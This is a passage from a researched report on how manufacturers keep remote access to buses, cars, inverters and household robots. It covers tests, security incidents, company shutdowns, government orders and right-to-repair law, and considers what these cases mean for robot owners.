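None of these companies meant to stop a customer's vehicle. Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, wanted to know whether a maker could do so on purpose. In the summer of 2025 it took two electric buses into a mountain, where the rock blocked outside signals. One was a new bus from Yutong, a Chinese company and the world's largest bus maker, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. The testers checked whether the buses could send pictures from their cameras and whether someone outside could influence how they ran.

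In *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo* (EMTA, 2025), Ruter reports that the buses' cameras were not connected to the internet. The VDL bus could not receive over-the-air updates. Yutong, however, could reach each of its buses directly for updates and diagnosis, and could access the battery and power supply management system through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable.

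Ruter did not report that anyone had actually stopped a bus this way. It found a route to a system that a bus needs to move, and inferred what the maker could do with it. The experts also found flaws in an update platform whose customers included Yutong, and the platform's provider fixed them. Such flaws would matter even if Yutong were entirely trustworthy.

*Norway stages European 'Cyberbus-Gate'*, an article in the German transport trade publication Nahverkehrspraxis, argues that the comparison was unfair because an older bus without online updates was bound to look safer. It adds that Ruter could have chosen a current European model with a modern connection. This is a fair criticism of any conclusion about Chinese buses in particular, but it does not affect the finding about what Yutong could access. In a later consultation paper on buying buses, *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav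 til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026), Norway's transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet) treats a supplier's direct access as a weakness that may exist in all modern buses, whatever their fuel or country of origin.

Yutong denied that it could control a bus remotely, calling this "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. In statements quoted by Nahverkehrspraxis, the company said that only the driver controls the accelerator, steering and brakes, and that no outside signal affects them. It also said that it tells customers what each update contains and installs it only with their consent. Its British dealer, Pelican, told the trade magazine routeone that Yutong could not change, update or slow a bus without the owner's involvement.

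The two sides were partly talking about different things. Ruter was concerned about the power supply, and a bus that loses power will stop no matter how independent its steering and brakes are. The Jeep recall, which became public eleven days before Ruter's results, is a good reason to doubt general assurances that a communications unit cannot affect driving. But it doesn't show how Yutong wired its buses, which only a technical test could determine.

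Yutong's answer about consent doesn't make clear whether the bus blocks software the customer hasn't approved or Yutong's staff just wait for the customer's approval. 1X's promises about its NEO robot are unclear in the same way.

Yutong said that customers who were still worried could remove the SIM card and the bus would run normally. Norwegian newspapers took up the idea, but Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), in *ITS Norway mener*, pointed out that Ruter never demonstrated it. (Tjomsland belongs to the Lion Cage project, which shares its name with the mountain test.) Ruter had only suggested that it might isolate the communications module that holds the card. A vehicle can also receive signals through Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite, and a tiny built-in chip can do the work of a SIM card unnoticed. Norwegian researchers planned to test the idea in the autumn of 2026.

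Ruter preferred to put its own barrier between the maker and the bus. The Yutong had only one connection to the outside, so a firewall there could block unwanted traffic. Ruter could also hold back updates and examine them before they reached the bus. Its chief executive, Bernt Reitan Jenssen, told the newspaper Aftenposten that the results were not as bad as he had feared. Ruter expects newer buses, with more driver assistance and more tightly connected systems, to be harder to isolate.

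Other public bodies have mostly relied on documents. In September 2026, Movia, which runs buses in Copenhagen, published a review in which the accounting firm EY found no documented reason to single out Chinese buses. EY used questionnaires and paperwork and did not test a bus, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026). In England, where Yutong made about 600 of the roughly 30,000 buses, workshops install the updates instead of Yutong sending them remotely, according to a government letter summarized by Beyond the Vote (2026). That is more useful than a questionnaire because a mechanic has to be present when the software changes.

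The Norwegian ministry considers it unlikely that Chinese actors would launch a cyberattack on their own country's vehicle brands, but it worries more about dependence. Without new measures, it expects that by 2033 about 60% of Norway's buses will come from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation. An attack on one supplier could then disable a large part of the fleet. In the terms used earlier for household robots, the ministry regards the maker as an insider whose threat is low now but could grow if relations between the countries worsened.

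### Staff tools and a stolen signature

Carmakers' employees also have remote access to customers' vehicles through their everyday tools. In January 2025 the security researchers Sam Curry and Shubham Shah described taking over an employee's account on a website that Subaru's staff used to manage its connected cars. The account let them look up a customer by name, phone number or license plate, then unlock, start or locate the car, or stop its engine. The site covered connected Subarus in the United States, Canada and Japan.

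Curry tried it on his mother's car, with her permission, and obtained a year of its movements, accurate to within a few yards. The pair also unlocked a friend's car after she gave them her license plate number. She confirmed that it had opened, but she had received no notice that a new person had access. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day of their report, and there is no evidence that criminals had found it first.

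The repair kept outsiders away from the website, but Subaru told Wired that some employees could still see customers' locations if their jobs required it, for example to send help after a crash. That justifies showing an employee where a car is now, but hardly a year of its location history. As with DJI's vacuums, the researchers had used access that the maker had built for itself.

Between June and November 2018, hackers used the update system of ASUS, a Taiwanese computer maker, to distribute malicious software. They disguised it as a version of ASUS Live Update, the program that updates ASUS computers, signed it with genuine ASUS certificates and delivered it from ASUS's own servers. Kaspersky, the security company that discovered the attack and announced it in March 2019, found the software on the machines of more than 57,000 of its customers and estimated that the total might be over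 a million. ASUS said the number of affected devices was small.

Both descriptions could be accurate, because the attackers wanted only a few of these computers. Their program compared each machine's network address with a built-in list of about 600 and did nothing more if the address wasn't on it. A customer who checked the update's signature would have found it valid, and a laboratory that installed the update on a spare laptop would have seen nothing wrong unless that laptop was on the list.

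The ASUS attack is firmer evidence than the backdoored robot policies described earlier, which researchers tried only in simulations and laboratories. Attackers used the company's signature to distribute software that behaved differently for selected customers, and nobody noticed for months. The software ran on laptops, but a robot checks signatures in the same way.

### Printers that started by themselves

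Bambu Lab makes 3D printers, which build objects by moving a hot nozzle over a plate and laying down melted plastic. On August 15, 2023, some owners found that their printers had started unrequested jobs overnight. A few machines had tried to print on top of a finished object still on the plate, which damaged them.

The company blamed its cloud service. The servers had kept print jobs during an outage and later sent them to the printers, long after the owners had finished with those jobs. The commands were genuine but arrived at the wrong time. No one had hacked anything, no employee had misbehaved, and the software on the printers had not changed.

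The 3D printer case may be the closest one here to a household robot, because the machine moved in an empty room on an instruction from a server. Unlike the printer, a robot moves around the home, so one that received last night's "clean the kitchen" command at three in the morning might meet a toddler or a cat on the stairs. The obvious precaution is to include in each command the time the owner gave it, and have the robot refuse any that are too old. The robot has to check this itself, since the server is the part that has failed.

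### What carries over to household robots

The technical lessons apply almost unchanged to household robots, because their makers can just as easily confuse two models or send out the wrong file. Makers can limit the damage by stopping an update at the first complaints and by having owners start the installation themselves.

A loss of power is likely to cause different injuries in household robots than in cars. A car that loses power on a highway can kill people, whereas a robot vacuum that stops in a hallway is a nuisance. But a Jeep without drive power keeps rolling, and its driver can steer it to the side of the road, while a humanoid robot needs power to stay upright. If the same kind of fault restarted the robot's main processor while it was carrying a pan of hot water, it could fall on someone nearby, and there might be no adult in the house to help.

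The biggest difference is in regulatory oversight. Under US law, a carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days, and the public can read the report. Drivers can also complain to NHTSA. In the Jeep case, the regulator telephoned the company four days after the update, and the recall followed three days later. Because of this system, anyone can look up how many Rivians failed and when the last one was repaired.

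Nothing comparable exists for the "drunken" Roombas of 2021. iRobot never had to publish how many robots were affected, what the cause was, or when it had repaired them all. General product safety law covers household robots, and the US Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall of one that burns or injures people. But an update that makes a robot move erratically, or send more pictures to its maker, would rarely meet that standard.

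Many countries also regulate vehicle software updates. UN Regulation 156, which took effect in 2021, covers cars, vans, trucks, buses and some farm vehicles. The European Union has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. The United States does not use it, so it did not govern the Rivian or Jeep updates there.

A maker that wants approval under the regulation must first get an official body to certify its system for managing updates, and must renew the certificate at least every three years. It has to protect updates against tampering, record which software is in which vehicles, and assess beforehand whether a change could affect safety. If the change affects something that regulators approved, such as the brakes, the maker has to go back to the regulators. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must return to its earlier software or a safe condition. Before installation, the maker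 has to tell the user what the update is for and which functions it changes.

Yutong cited its certificate under this regulation in its defense against Ruter. The certificate is evidence that the company has a documented update process, but it doesn't establish that Yutong lacks the power to stop a bus. The regulation is written for makers that have access to their vehicles, and is meant to ensure they use that access carefully.

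Household robots have no equivalent of the rules for car updates, and most owners would benefit from one. Release notes as vague as iRobot's would probably not be enough for a car. Under similar rules, a robot maker would also have to consider safety before changing how a robot moves, and keep a record that an investigator could read later.

Robot owners also have less bargaining power. Ruter uses about 300 Yutong buses, can write its demands into the next contract, and could afford to hire experts and test buses inside a mountain. A family with one robot can't do any of this. The law also gives car owners some help with repairs. Massachusetts, for example, requires carmakers to share vehicle data with independent garages.

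Extending the vehicle rules to robots would leave the final decision on updates with the maker. Regulation 156 requires the maker to tell users about an update but not to get their agreement, and a recall begins only after something has gone wrong. Neither would have given the Model S owners a way to keep their batteries' full capacity.

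## Remote disabling, company failure and government orders

A maker's remote access to a robot can outlast the people who designed that access and any promises they made. It depends on signing keys, servers, staff accounts and the internet addresses that the robots contact. Anyone who buys or steals these can do whatever the original maker could. A government can get the same result by ordering the maker to act. If nobody keeps the servers running, the robots lose every function that depends on them.

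### The iLife vacuum that stopped

In 2025 an engineer named Harishankar published an account of his iLife A11, a $300 robot vacuum. He had monitored its network traffic and found it sending logs and telemetry to the maker, which he had not agreed to. On his home network, he blocked the addresses of the telemetry servers but not those of the firmware and update servers. The vacuum kept working for a while, then would not turn on.

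Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum* recounts how technicians at a service center then switched the vacuum on and found nothing wrong. At home it ran for a few days and failed again. After several such rounds, the center refused to take it, saying the warranty had ended, and Harishankar took it apart.

He got into the robot's computer through a debugging connection that had no password. One program on it started and supervised all the others, including the one that drove the robot. In the logs he found a command timestamped at the moment the vacuum had stopped working. He reversed the change, restarted the robot, and it ran. He later added hardware and wrote scripts so it could work without the maker's servers.

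Harishankar concluded that "someone—or something" had sent a kill command, but left open whether it was a punishment or an automatic rule. Tom's Hardware was more certain, calling it "clearly a kill command" and writing that the maker had "decided to just kill it". The article includes no reply from iLife, which does not appear to have answered publicly.

The trips to the service center are good evidence that blocking the servers caused the failure, because the same machine worked on an open network and repeatedly failed on the filtered one. They don't show that anyone sent a command. A robot that can't upload its logs might keep saving them until its storage is full, and then fail to start. That would take a few days, and a firmware reset at the service center would clear the storage. The robot's startup program might also stop if a server never replied.

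Harishankar's repair counts against the full-storage explanation, since reversing one change would not empty the storage. But the robot's own software could have made that change after detecting a fault, or an update could have, since the update servers were still reachable. When corbet, a user of a social network for Linux developers, shared the story, one reader objected that everything depended on Harishankar's interpretation of a single log line. The objection is fair, because a log line can record that a command arrived without recording who sent it or why.

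Someone with another A11 could test this by resetting the robot and then blocking every server, including those for updates. If it still stopped after a few days, no outside command would be needed to explain the failure. If it ran for months when fully cut off, but stopped when only telemetry was blocked, a message from the maker would be a much more likely cause. It would also help to record the network traffic at the moment of failure and to analyze the program that handled the logged command. Only iLife's server records could show whether a person was involved.

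On present evidence, badly written software or an automatic rule is a more likely cause than an employee singling out one customer. An automatic rule would still be remote disabling. One Tom's Hardware reader reasonably suggested that a maker might want such a rule because it may be liable for injuries caused by robots it can't monitor. If that was iLife's reason, it should have told its technicians. Whatever the cause, Harishankar could not refuse the telemetry and keep a working vacuum until he had taken it apart, which very few owners could do.

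### Solar inverters that displayed a reason

A clearer case of disabling involved solar inverters, which turn the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that household appliances use. In mid-November 2024, inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working and displayed a message. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* describes a photograph of one screen, with a message that the owner could not use the inverter in Pakistan, the United States or the United Kingdom and should contact a named company in each country.

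Deye also builds inverters that an American company, Sol-Ark, sells under its own name. Sol-Ark had held exclusive US sales rights since 2018, according to BornCity, but other companies had been importing Deye-branded inverters. EG4 Electronics (2024), a Sol-Ark competitor, noted that the messages on the screens referred to exclusivity agreements.

Both companies denied responsibility. In heise online's *Photovoltaics*, Deye said that "a few inverters", all in the United States, had displayed a pop-up, and that it had not remotely controlled or affected them. It explained that the inverters regularly check whether they are authorized and automatically display the warning if the check fails. Deye said the purpose was safety, because these models lacked certification under the American UL standards. Sol-Ark said that it had no control over Deye's actions and that none of the inverters were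 its own brand, but it offered the affected households discounted replacements until the end of the year.

Even if Deye's denial is accurate and no employee manually disabled the inverters in November, Deye had built the check they failed and written its rule. Deye did not explain whether an inverter consults a server or a list stored in its firmware. BornCity took Sol-Ark's statement to mean that Deye inverters without an internet connection kept working. That would suggest a server, but it is a blogger's reading of a statement by a company with an interest in the dispute.

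The safety explanation is hard to reconcile with messages about exclusivity agreements. The problem probably also extended beyond the United States, because BornCity collected reports from Canada, Puerto Rico and Panama. In an unverified comment under the article, a German with a house in Costa Rica wrote that a European model had shut down there too. The commenter said the house had no power or running water for 16 days, until Deye supplied a code.

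The evidence is much better than in the iLife case, although no one has published a count of the inverters and Deye's motive is disputed. Several owners lost power at around the same time, their screens displayed a reason, and the manufacturer confirmed that it had built in the mechanism. A robot maker could use the same kind of check to enforce its sales territories. A family that bought a second-hand robot from abroad, or took one to another country when they moved, might then find that it no longer worked.

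### Moxie and the last update

Embodied, an American company, sold a small robot called Moxie that talked with children. In December 2024 it told customers that it was closing and that the robots would probably stop working within days. According to Embodied's *Closing FAQs*, the main investor in a funding round had withdrawn at the last minute. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) pointed out that parents had lost several hundred dollars and had to explain the loss to their children.

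Embodied's Moxie robots depended on the company's servers for conversation, and Embodied could no longer pay for those servers. The robots' motors and speakers still worked, and no one at the company wanted to disable the robots.

Soon afterwards came OpenMoxie, replacement server software that an owner can run on a home computer instead of relying on Embodied's cloud. The notice *OpenMoxie Release* explains that the owner first had to install one last over-the-air update, version 24.10.803, which presumably let the robot accept a server other than Embodied's. The notice offers no customer support and refers questions to an online forum. As first released, OpenMoxie needed an account with OpenAI, whose language model produced the robot's side of the conversation, so families still depended on an outside company.

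Embodied used its update channel to hand control of Moxie to the owners, which is one of the better uses of such a channel. This worked only because someone prepared the software while the company could still deliver updates. A family that had stored its Moxie and missed the last update might have had no way to revive it.

### Neato's broken promise

Neato's vacuums lost their servers although its parent company, the German manufacturer Vorwerk, was still in business. Vorwerk bought the American firm in 2017 and closed it in 2023. It kept a team of 14 in Milan to maintain Neato's cloud service for "at least five years", according to heise online's *Vorwerk subsidiary Neato shuts down cloud server, hoovers lose functions*. In October 2025, less than halfway through that period, Neato announced that it was ending the service.

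Owners of Neato vacuums lost the app, cleaning schedules and maps. Neato Robotics' *Announcement* (2025) told them that "Robots still work" and that pressing the button once would start a clean of the whole house. But heise online expected that the vacuums would no longer recognize previously learned rooms or restricted zones. An owner who had used a restricted zone to protect a dog's water bowl would then have to block off that corner with furniture.

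Neato's stated reason was that security standards and legal requirements had advanced since 2023 and that its old servers could not meet them. This deserves some weight, since even servers that DJI and SharkNinja still maintained had exposed customers' robots. The reason is weaker because Vorwerk did not give owners another way to control their vacuums.

Petitioners asked Vorwerk to restore the Neato cloud service, publish the source code, or let the vacuums connect to Home Assistant, a free program for running household devices. According to heise online's *Vorwerk shuts down Neato cloud*, the company said it had considered publishing the code but found this unfeasible for now because of intellectual property, hardware still under warranty and overlaps with its other products. These are real obstacles, especially where a company has licensed parts of its software from others, but Vorwerk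 could have dealt with them between 2023 and 2025, when it already knew the service would end.

The petition on openPetition (2025) collected 5,456 signatures. In April 2026 its organizer reported that Italy's competition authority had opened an investigation of Vorwerk and searched its offices there. Vorwerk offered a free Kobold VR7, one of its own vacuums, only to people who had bought a Neato after the closure was announced in May 2023. Neato Robotics' *Vorwerk launches voluntary exchange program for Neato customers in Europe* limits the offer to Europe. In that statement, Neato's European company thanks Vorwerk for an "exceptional gesture" and describes the decision to end the service as Neato's own. Vorwerk owned Neato and had made the five-year promise, so which company made the decision should matter little to a customer.

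### iRobot's sale to Picea

iRobot filed for bankruptcy protection in December 2025 and agreed to a takeover by Picea Robotics, a Chinese company that was both its main manufacturer and its lender. Fortune (2025) put iRobot's share of the US robot vacuum market at 42%. In the worst case, it reported, Roombas would go on cleaning without the app or the cloud.

That did not happen. Picea completed the purchase on January 23, 2026, and iRobot has continued to send updates, including the August 2026 version described earlier. Because Picea bought all the shares in iRobot, robot owners did not have to approve anything, and the same company presumably still holds the signing keys and customer accounts.

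iRobot (2026) announced several safeguards at the same time. A new American subsidiary, iRobot Safe, is responsible for protecting US customers' data. It has a board of US citizens and an independent data security officer. iRobot's headquarters and some of its engineering stay in Massachusetts. Android Authority's *What to expect next for your Roomba (and its data)* (2026) calls iRobot Safe "US-controlled", which is a reasonable description of its board, although Picea owns it through iRobot.

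The protections for customers outside the US are less clear. TechRadar's *The iRobot takeover is complete* notes that the safeguards are also meant to cover European data, but iRobot makes iRobot Safe responsible only for US data and leaves the rest to unspecified "other iRobot controls".

The announcement mentions protecting "connected devices" as well as data, but it doesn't say who approves firmware updates, who holds the signing keys or who can send a Roomba a command. This gap is serious because a data security officer who can't block an update has no control over what the robots will collect next year, even if the officer can lock a database. iRobot could close the gap by requiring iRobot Safe's signature on every update and programming the robots to reject any update without it. It may already have such a rule, but it hasn't announced one.

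US bankruptcy law has a similar gap. If a bankrupt company's privacy policy promised not to pass on customers' personal information, a court must approve any sale that would break that promise, normally after an independent ombudsman has examined the sale. The law has no equivalent procedure for selling the power to change what customers' machines do.

### Orders to listen and to write firmware

A government can use a maker's access without buying the company. American courts have considered how far they can compel a company to help, but haven't settled the most important questions.

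In 2003 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, decided *The Company v. United States*, a case about a car assistance system. Drivers could ask for help through the system's microphone and mobile phone connection. If someone stole the car, the company could open the connection and listen to the people inside. The FBI obtained court orders requiring the company to use this function on a suspect's car. The company complied at first and then objected.

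Under the federal wiretap law, a court can order a communications provider, landlord, custodian "or other person" to give the technical assistance that an interception needs. The assistance must cause "a minimum of interference" with the company's service to its customer. Two of the three judges held that the law covered the company but that this order went too far. The driver could not use the system while the FBI was listening, even in an emergency, and the majority did not accept a complete loss of service as a minimum of interference. The third judge disagreed, arguing that the law allows whatever interference the interception requires.

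The court decided the case on the interruption of the service, although the ruling is sometimes taken as a ban on listening through a customer's own device. If a robot vacuum sent sound from its microphone while cleaning as usual, its service would not be interrupted, so on the majority's reasoning its maker would have a weaker objection than the car company had.

In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get around the protections on a locked iPhone used by one of the attackers in a shooting in San Bernardino, California. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, and it enforced increasing delays between guesses. Apple, which contested the order, would have had to write a special version of its firmware, restrict it to that one phone and sign it, because the phone would reject firmware without Apple's signature.

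The order relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to carry out their work. In a 1977 case about a telephone company, the Supreme Court had considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how much the order burdened it and whether the government needed its help. The government argued that Apple was closely involved because it controlled which software the phone would run, and that the order affected only one device. Apple replied that Congress had never authorized such an order, that forcing it to write code violated its freedom of speech, and that other police forces would soon demand the same.

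The government withdrew its request in March, saying that an outside party had shown it a way into the phone. A judge in New York had meanwhile refused a similar request in a drug case, and the government later obtained the passcode to that phone. Neither case settled whether an American court can make a company write and sign firmware for use against its own customer, and the question remains disputed.

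Apple's software would have gone onto an iPhone the FBI already had. A robot maker that can choose software for individual robots, as iRobot apparently could in 2021, could send altered firmware to one household's robot while it was in use, and to the owner it would look like an ordinary update. Apple also argued that the work would be a heavy burden, but that argument would be weaker for a maker that already had the tools.

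### China's National Intelligence Law

People who worry about Chinese robots usually cite China's National Intelligence Law, adopted in 2017 and amended in 2018. Article 7 requires all organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask organizations and citizens for the help the agencies need. Article 8 requires the agencies to act lawfully and to protect the rights of individuals and organizations.

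The law doesn't mention firmware, signing keys or customers' cameras, so its effect on a robot maker depends on how officials interpret "support". Many Western officials read Article 7 as a duty to hand over data or provide access on request. Lawyers hired by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, argued that the law doesn't empower agencies to make a company plant a backdoor and doesn't extend to subsidiaries abroad. Critics replied that a company in China would have little chance of refusing the security services, whatever the law said.

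The critics have the stronger argument. Apple and the car assistance company both challenged orders in court, and the public could read the arguments. No Chinese robot maker is publicly known to have challenged a request of this kind. American secrecy orders can also prevent a company from telling its customers about surveillance, so the difference is one of degree, though a large one. None of this is evidence that Chinese intelligence has used a household robot, and no such case is publicly known.

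Even if Unitree's reports go to Singapore, as the company says, staff in China may be able to log in to the server, and Article 7 applies to them. The same question arises for iRobot, because Picea is a Shenzhen company. iRobot Safe is meant to keep Picea away from American customers' data, but how well it would withstand a demand from the Chinese government depends on who is technically able to reach the servers and sign the updates.

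### An American order that could end updates

The US government has responded to such worries by restricting sales. On July 28, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission, which approves communications equipment, added foreign-made mobile robots and power inverters to its Covered List of products it considers threats to national security. The restriction applies to foreign-made products whatever the company's nationality (FCC, 2026). New models can't go on sale without special approval. Stores can still sell models the FCC had already approved, and people can still use the robots they own.

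The listing also almost blocked security patches. US rules treat some software updates as changes to approved equipment, and a 2025 rule barred such changes for products on the list. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains that, read literally, this would have blocked even security patches for robots already in people's homes. According to an FCC notice (2026), the agency suspended the prohibition on the same day, as it had for drones a few months earlier.

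The suspension lasts at least until January 1, 2029, and covers updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers". A fix for a security hole clearly qualifies, but a new cleaning mode might not. Consumer Reports' *What the FCC Ban on Foreign-Made Robot Vacuums Means for U.S. Consumers* warns that owners might stop getting updates after that date, although the government could extend the suspension. Justin Stewart, who works on digital security at Consumer Reports, criticizes the application for special approval, which has questions about a company's structure and supply chain but none about encryption or authentication.

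The order therefore restricts where companies build robots but leaves their remote powers over them largely unchanged. If the suspension ends in 2029, an owner could have a vacuum that still accepts commands from its maker's server but can no longer receive fixes for firmware flaws.

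## Right to repair and the law on changing a robot's software

Owners who can't rely on a maker for updates may want to fix or reprogram the robot themselves, or pay a local shop to do it. A maker can prevent this without sending the robot any commands, by keeping its diagnostic software to itself, programming the robot to reject unapproved parts, and using copyright law against people who break its software locks. "Right to repair" laws limit these practices by requiring makers to supply parts, tools and manuals to owners and independent shops. These laws mostly concern broken machines, so they help less when an owner objects to a change in a working robot.

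### How a maker controls repairs from a distance

When a wheel motor jams, the robot stores a fault code. A technician may need the maker's service software to read the code, clear it or calibrate a new motor, and that software may work only after she logs in to the maker's server. The maker can then control who repairs the robot by deciding who gets a login. Yarbo refuses to give owners their robots' administrator passwords, which has a similar effect, although Yarbo has a security reason for refusing.

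Parts pairing is software that makes a replacement part work only after the maker approves it. At the factory, the maker records the serial numbers of the battery, camera and other parts in the robot's memory, and the robot checks them each time it starts. If it finds a battery whose serial number doesn't match, it may stay still, switch off a function or show a warning. A genuine battery from another robot of the same model would also fail this check. If the approval has to come from a server, nobody can replace a paired part after the maker shuts that server down.

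### Copyright law against breaking software locks

In 1998 Congress added section 1201 to US copyright law, mainly to stop people from copying films and music. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems* gives the text, which bans getting around "a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Firmware is a copyrighted work, so the ban can apply to an owner who doesn't want to copy anything. Nathan Proctor, who leads the repair campaign of the consumer group U.S. PIRG, told TechNation that companies use this "quirk in copyright law" to block repairs.

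The ban applies only if the robot has a digital lock to break. The engineer who revived his iLife vacuum used a debugging connection that had no password, so he probably had nothing to circumvent. The owner of a robot with secure boot, however, faces a legal obstacle as well as a technical one.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the ban. The current list, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention*, lets people break a lock on a device "primarily designed for use by consumers" when this is necessary to diagnose, maintain or repair it. This should cover a robot vacuum, a yard robot or a NEO, but perhaps not a Unitree G1 designed for laboratories.

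The exemption defines repair as restoring a device to its original specifications, including any authorized changes to them. Replacing a paired battery fits that definition, but installing software that makes a vacuum drive more slowly or stops it from sending floor maps probably doesn't. An owner who wants to reverse an update could argue that the older software was the original specification, but the maker would reply that it had authorized the update.

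Owners of some other products have more freedom to change the software. The vehicle exemption allows "lawful modification" as well as repair, so a farmer may make changes to a tractor's software that a family may not make to a vacuum's. Separate exemptions let people install other software on phones, smart televisions, voice assistants and routers. Players may also modify some video games to restore access after the publisher closes the server that checked their copies. No exemption does the same for robots, although a Neato owner could argue that restoring the lost cleaning schedules is a repair.

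Two permanent exceptions in section 1201 might help. One lets people break a digital lock to make an independently written program work with existing software, and it can cover the tools they need. Valetudo, the free software that replaces a vacuum's cloud service, plausibly qualifies. The other lets people disable hidden collection of personal information, but only information about their "online activities", which probably doesn't include a map of someone's bedroom.

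Independent inspectors have an exemption for good-faith research into security flaws, but it doesn't protect them from other laws, such as the one against computer hacking. It also may not cover examining a learned policy for reasons other than security, such as finding out whether a robot behaves worse around disabled residents. In 2024 the Copyright Office refused a separate exemption for "trustworthiness" research on AI systems (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption*, 2024).

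The repair exemption's most serious omission is that it does not cover unlocking tools or services. Section 1201 separately bans making, selling or giving away products and services whose main purpose is to break software locks. The Librarian of Congress has no power to make exceptions to that ban, according to the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021). An owner may therefore unlock her own vacuum to fix it, but a programmer who publishes an unlocking tool or a shop that advertises unlocking as a service takes a legal risk. Few owners can write such a tool themselves, so most get little from the exemption.

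The exemptions are up for renewal in October 2027. The U.S. Copyright Office plans to recommend renewing all of them except the one for repairing medical devices, which it will reconsider after objections (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software* describes a September 2026 ruling that supports this exemption by holding that using copyrighted software to repair medical devices is fair use and so needs no permission from the copyright holder. The reasoning would probably help people who repair robots, but it doesn't legalize the tools.

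### The case for open repair and the case against it

Repair advocates argue first that a maker with no competition can charge what it likes and take its time, because an owner whose $20,000 robot needs a paired part has nowhere else to go. They also argue that someone who has paid for a machine should decide who opens it. Where the maker is an insider, their best argument is that independent repair lets outsiders inspect the robot. Makris found Yarbo's tunnel by looking through the robot's files, and a maker that controls who may repair a robot also largely controls who sees inside it.

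Makers answer that a bad repair can injure people who had no say in it. A badly fitted lithium battery can catch fire, and a mower with a bypassed blade sensor can maim a child. The victims may sue the maker, even though it had no part in the repair. Pairing parts to one robot also discourages theft, because a thief can't sell parts that won't work in another. Makers also argue that sharing service tools is a security risk. Software that can recalibrate a motor may also be able to replace firmware, and if thousands of shops have a copy, criminals will eventually get one.

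In May 2021 the FTC examined manufacturers' justifications for restricting repairs in *Nixing the Fix*, a report to Congress based on a public workshop, submitted research and comments from both sides. It found "scant evidence" to support them. Makers had warned about battery fires but produced little evidence that independent shops caused more injuries than authorized ones. The FTC also found no empirical evidence that independent shops were more or less likely to misuse customers' data.

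Makers see warranty claims and accident reports, and they had every reason to submit any figures that helped them. Their failure to do so counts against them, though it doesn't prove that independent repairs are equally safe. The report is weaker evidence about robots because it dealt largely with phones and cars, and a robot, unlike a phone, can fall on someone after a bad repair.

The injury argument also supports some restrictions better than others. A robot that warns its owner about an unknown battery provides most of the safety benefit of one that refuses to start. Access to manuals and genuine parts would also make independent repairs safer. The theft argument is stronger, but a maker could limit the block to parts from robots that owners have reported stolen.

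### Massachusetts and remote access to cars

The longest legal fight over repair and remote access concerns cars. In November 2020 about three-quarters of Massachusetts voters approved the Data Access Law. The law requires cars that use telematics, starting with model year 2022, to have "an inter-operable, standardized and open access platform", according to the law firm Seyfarth. Owners would see their car's mechanical data in a phone app and could share it with any garage, according to Nelson Mullins' *2026 Shaping Up to Be Big Year for Access to Vehicle-Generated Telematics*.

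The law let owners and garages read a car's data and, where a repair required it, send commands to parts of the car. Under another provision, access to the diagnostic system must be standardized and "not require any authorization" by the maker (Bigelow and Wilson, 2026, *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision*).

The carmakers' trade association sued within weeks, and the state held off enforcing the law while the case went on. In 2023 a new attorney general decided to start enforcing it on June 1. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Defendant's Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiff's Emergency Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2023) quotes her argument that voters "deserve the benefit of the law they approved more than two years ago".

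On June 13, the road safety regulator NHTSA told 22 carmakers not to comply with the state law, saying that federal safety law overrode it. NHTSA warned that attackers anywhere in the world could use open remote access to send dangerous commands to many cars at once, including commands that affect steering, acceleration and brakes.

Carmakers already had much of the power that worried NHTSA. Subaru's staff website, for example, let employees unlock cars and stop their engines. But the Massachusetts law would have let many more people use such a system, and each of them could lose a password. NHTSA had good reason to object to long-range commands, although its letter did little to limit the carmakers' own access.

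In August 2023, after discussions with the attorney general's office, NHTSA accepted a compromise under which carmakers could comply by giving garages short-range wireless access, for instance through Bluetooth, without opening the long-range connection. Mechanics would get the data and commands they needed through a connection that a remote attacker could not use.

The trade association continued its lawsuit and lost in February 2025. The judge found that it lacked standing to sue and had not shown that the state law obstructed federal law, according to MLex's *US automakers fail to get Massachusetts right-to-repair law blocked* (2025). Law360's *Alliance for Automotive Innovation v. Andrea Joy Campbell* adds that the ruling rested on a narrow reading of the law's scope, so the ruling doesn't endorse the open remote access that had alarmed NHTSA. The association told WBUR (2025) that the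 decision would create security risks for drivers.

The case then went to the federal appeals court for New England. At the hearing on February 3, 2026, one judge said she was "troubled" by parts of the law, according to Bigelow (2026), in *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law*. The judges urged both sides to find a technical solution through mediation. The attorney general declined, partly because her office can't rewrite a statute. The court had not ruled when Bigelow and Wilson wrote in late August, so the 2025 decision remains the latest ruling.

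Maine has a similar law and has given carmakers until September 1, 2027 to provide a standard platform for owner-authorized access. In May 2026, a congressional committee removed wireless data access from a national car repair bill, which would still give garages a right to the same diagnostic information as dealers.

### Repairing a robot at close range

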